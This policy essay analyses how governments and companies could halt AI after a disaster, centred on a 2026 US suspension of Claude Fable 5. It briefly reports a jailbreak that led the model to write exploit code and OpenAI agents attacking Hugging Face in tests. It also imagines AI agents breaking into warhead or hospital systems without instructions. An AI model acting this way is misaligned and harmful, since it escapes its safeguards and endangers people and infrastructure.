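Some AI restrictions can take effect much faster than a nuclear phase-out because companies supply models remotely. A company can switch off a model worldwide within hours, without dismantling anything. But few governments can order this. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) notes that most work on the most advanced AI takes place in the United States. China is the other main provider state. Nearly every other country is a user state, although Taiwan and the Netherlands could slow training elsewhere by withholding chips or the machines that make them.

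A country also has more to lose by halting AI alone than by closing its reactors alone. A government that halts AI training may fear that other countries will gain a military advantage by continuing, a fear Germany did not have about France when it closed its reactors. Yudkowsky, whom Bensinger quotes, adds that nuclear weapons were easier to control because they did not also make their owners rich.

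People may not even agree that AI caused the disaster. Donald Hobson imagined a scenario in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts blame an AI that broke into the control systems, while others blame human hackers, thieves or an accident. A year later, the case against AI is fairly convincing, but the public remains unsure, the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI was responsible. Britain already had a milder version of this problem after the attack on its benefits ministry in November 2026.

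Companies can stop training without waiting for a government. In 2022, a reader of Soares's post suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading developers to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause or delay some of their work after the agent incidents of 2026. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* calls these delays short and criticizes companies for showing no willingness to co-ordinate a safer approach.

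### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model for the general public, and gave selected organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees.

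Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an export control order that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that the method got the model to find certain software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example, so outsiders could check the claim.

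The US order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. Even if it had been able to, nearly everyone outside the United States would have lost access. Indian companies lost access days after Anthropic expanded its early-access programme to include them, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*.

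The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had added a program that detects requests linked to the jailbreak and sends them to an older model. Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations.

One decision in a provider state thus affected users in every country where Anthropic offered the models. But it probably stopped very little use of AI. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models remained available, and Fable 5 was only three days old, so few customers can have depended on it.

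The case also may not show how Washington would treat another company. The Trump administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

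The June order fits poorly with Soares's prediction of inaction, since the government withdrew a commercial product within days even though nobody had died. But critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, NDTV Profit reports, and they would press that argument harder if a suspension lasted a year.

Export controls are less useful against accidents during testing. A month after the order, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an American company's tests. Requiring licences for foreign users might not have prevented the attack.

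### How much use could one country stop?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user state accounts for 15 per cent of the world's use of AI agents, while companies based in a provider state serve 80 per cent. The user state could stop at most 15 per cent of world use by banning agents, while the provider state could stop up to 80 per cent by ordering its companies to stop supplying them.

Displacement reduces both figures. The amount a ban stops is

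*use stopped* = *s* × (1 − *m*)

where *s* is the share of world use that the ban reaches and *m* is the fraction of that use that moves to a supplier or place beyond its reach. If half of the provider state's customers switch to foreign companies or downloaded models, the ban stops 80 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

| Who bans AI agents | Share of use reached | Fraction that moves | Use stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
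| One user state | 15% | None | 15% |
| One user state | 15% | One third | 10% |
| Three user states of the same size | 45% | One third | 30% |
| Main provider state | 80% | None | 80% |
| Main provider state | 80% | Half | 40% |
| Main provider state | 80% | Nine tenths | 8% |
| Two provider states | 95% | One fifth | 76% |

The provider state's ban stops more use than a perfectly enforced ban in the user state, unless the provider state's customers move over 81 per cent of their use elsewhere. User states can close some of the gap by acting together. A second provider state that joins the ban adds only 15 percentage points of reach in this example, but it helps mainly by removing the most convenient alternative.

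Users can't all switch suppliers at once. In the example, suppliers outside the main provider state supply 20 per cent of the world's AI use. To take over half of what that state's companies supply, they would need to supply 60 per cent, three times as much as before. They would first have to find the chips, so switching should weaken a ban of a few weeks less than one lasting a year.

Customers can also switch to an older or slightly different product from the same company, as Fable 5's users could. Banning one named model may therefore stop almost no deployment. A ban on every AI agent would stop much more, but it would also meet much more resistance.

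Stopping a share of use also doesn't remove an equal share of the danger. A user state that bans agents protects its people from the agents they would have run themselves, but an agent running on a server abroad could still attack the state's hospitals.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. On that estimate, if a government made its companies withdraw their newest models, anyone could download something about as capable three months later, as long as open-weight developers kept working.

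By December 2026 the estimate was more than a year old, and the lag may have grown or shrunk since. The estimate also averages over many abilities, and there may have been no lag on the narrow task behind the Fable 5 order. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic said the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same weaknesses.

If open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, halting the supply of closed models would work only temporarily unless open-weight developers stop as well. Governments would still have some influence, because the largest open-weight models need powerful servers, which many customers rent from a few cloud companies. An order to those companies could keep ordinary businesses from running a banned model, but it would do little against a criminal group or a foreign government with its own machines.

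### Four jurisdictions after a disaster

The likely response depends on what happened and who supplied the model. Suppose an AI agent sold by an American company disables hospital computers for several days, hundreds of patients die, and investigators soon confirm that the agent acted without instructions. Here "at home" means the victims were in the jurisdiction, wherever the company was based. The forecasts are judgements based on the predictors and the earlier cases.

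| Jurisdiction | Disaster at home | Disaster abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Model suspended within days, wider pause possible | Review, with pressure on the company to withdraw the model |
| China | Swift suspensions and inspections, development continues | Review and tighter rules for Chinese agents |
| European Union | National suspensions within days, then an EU restriction | Same model probably suspended, other models stay in use |
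| Malaysia | Service blocked within days, restored after promises | Follows larger regulators |

The United States is the hardest to predict. The Fable 5 order showed that officials can act within days, and bills already in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models. Voters' worries about AI would make it risky to defend the company after American deaths. But the economy increasingly depends on AI investment, the president has argued against slowing down, and new legislation would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. The government is therefore much more likely to suspend one model than to impose a long moratorium on all advanced models. After deaths abroad, an American company might withdraw the agent before its government forced it to. If the model were Chinese, Washington would probably ban it and use the disaster as a reason to speed up American AI development.

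China's government can stop a domestic company without waiting for parliament or the courts. After Fukushima, it used similar power to freeze reactor approvals, then resumed building. Its rivalry with the United States gives it more reason to resume AI development quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their services in China, so a disaster there would more likely involve a Chinese model. If that model were open-weight, the government could stop companies from hosting it in China but could not recall copies abroad. After an American disaster, the government would have few American services to suspend, but it would probably inspect similar Chinese products.

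In the EU, national regulators could probably move first, as Italy's did with ChatGPT. Deaths would give other regulators a much stronger reason to follow than a data leak did, because a minister who waited could be blamed for the next disaster. The Commission could then use its powers under the AI Act to extend the restriction to the whole market. Europe has fewer large AI developers to protect than the United States, but its companies and public services use American models and would need substitutes. The halt on GM crops lasted for years partly because supermarkets had nothing to lose by it, whereas few European businesses could stop using AI without losing something.

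Malaysia is an example of a smaller country that uses AI models supplied from abroad. It can block a service quickly, as it did with Grok, but it has little influence over an American supplier. Its regulator would probably restore access once the company offered safeguards. After a disaster abroad, Malaysia would have good reason to copy larger regulators, which have more information. If the supplier's home government withdrew the model, Malaysia would not have to decide whether to block it.

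If the cause were disputed, all of these forecasts would be weaker, especially for disasters abroad. Governments would have an excuse to wait, and each could choose the explanation that suited its existing policy.

### What would favour a general halt

A worldwide halt would require the United States and China to act together. If both stopped their companies from supplying the most advanced models, users would have few comparable services to move to, and neither country would fall behind the other. Each would still suspect the other of cheating, because although a large data centre is hard to hide, outsiders cannot easily tell what it is computing. TekhneMakre objected that developers could disguise AI work as other computing.

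A worldwide halt would also be more likely if every leading model shared the fault that caused the disaster. If investigators traced it to one company's mistake, other governments could suspend only that company's product, much as they grounded the 737 MAX and let other aircraft fly. They would lose that option if evidence showed that the same thing could happen with any advanced model. In June, Anthropic objected to recalling models over every narrow jailbreak, warning that this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A government frightened by a disaster might still apply a similar standard.

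To halt deployment everywhere, an AI disaster would have to do its harm in a provider state or in several countries at once. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government acted in its own waters and left British and Brazilian drilling alone. Hundreds of deaths in a user state might not lead it to shut down an American industry.

A general halt would also need a plan written before the disaster. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand what such an event would mean. The plan would need an agreed list of the models covered, a way to check data centres, and conditions for restarting. Without those conditions, governments would fear that a pause meant to last a month could last years, and would be less willing to begin one.

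The easiest halt to agree on would last a few weeks and cover only the newest models. Governments have copied one another most readily when a measure was easy to reverse, and customers could go back to older models during the halt. Stopping every AI system would be far harder, since banks, hospitals and governments would have to replace tools they use every day.
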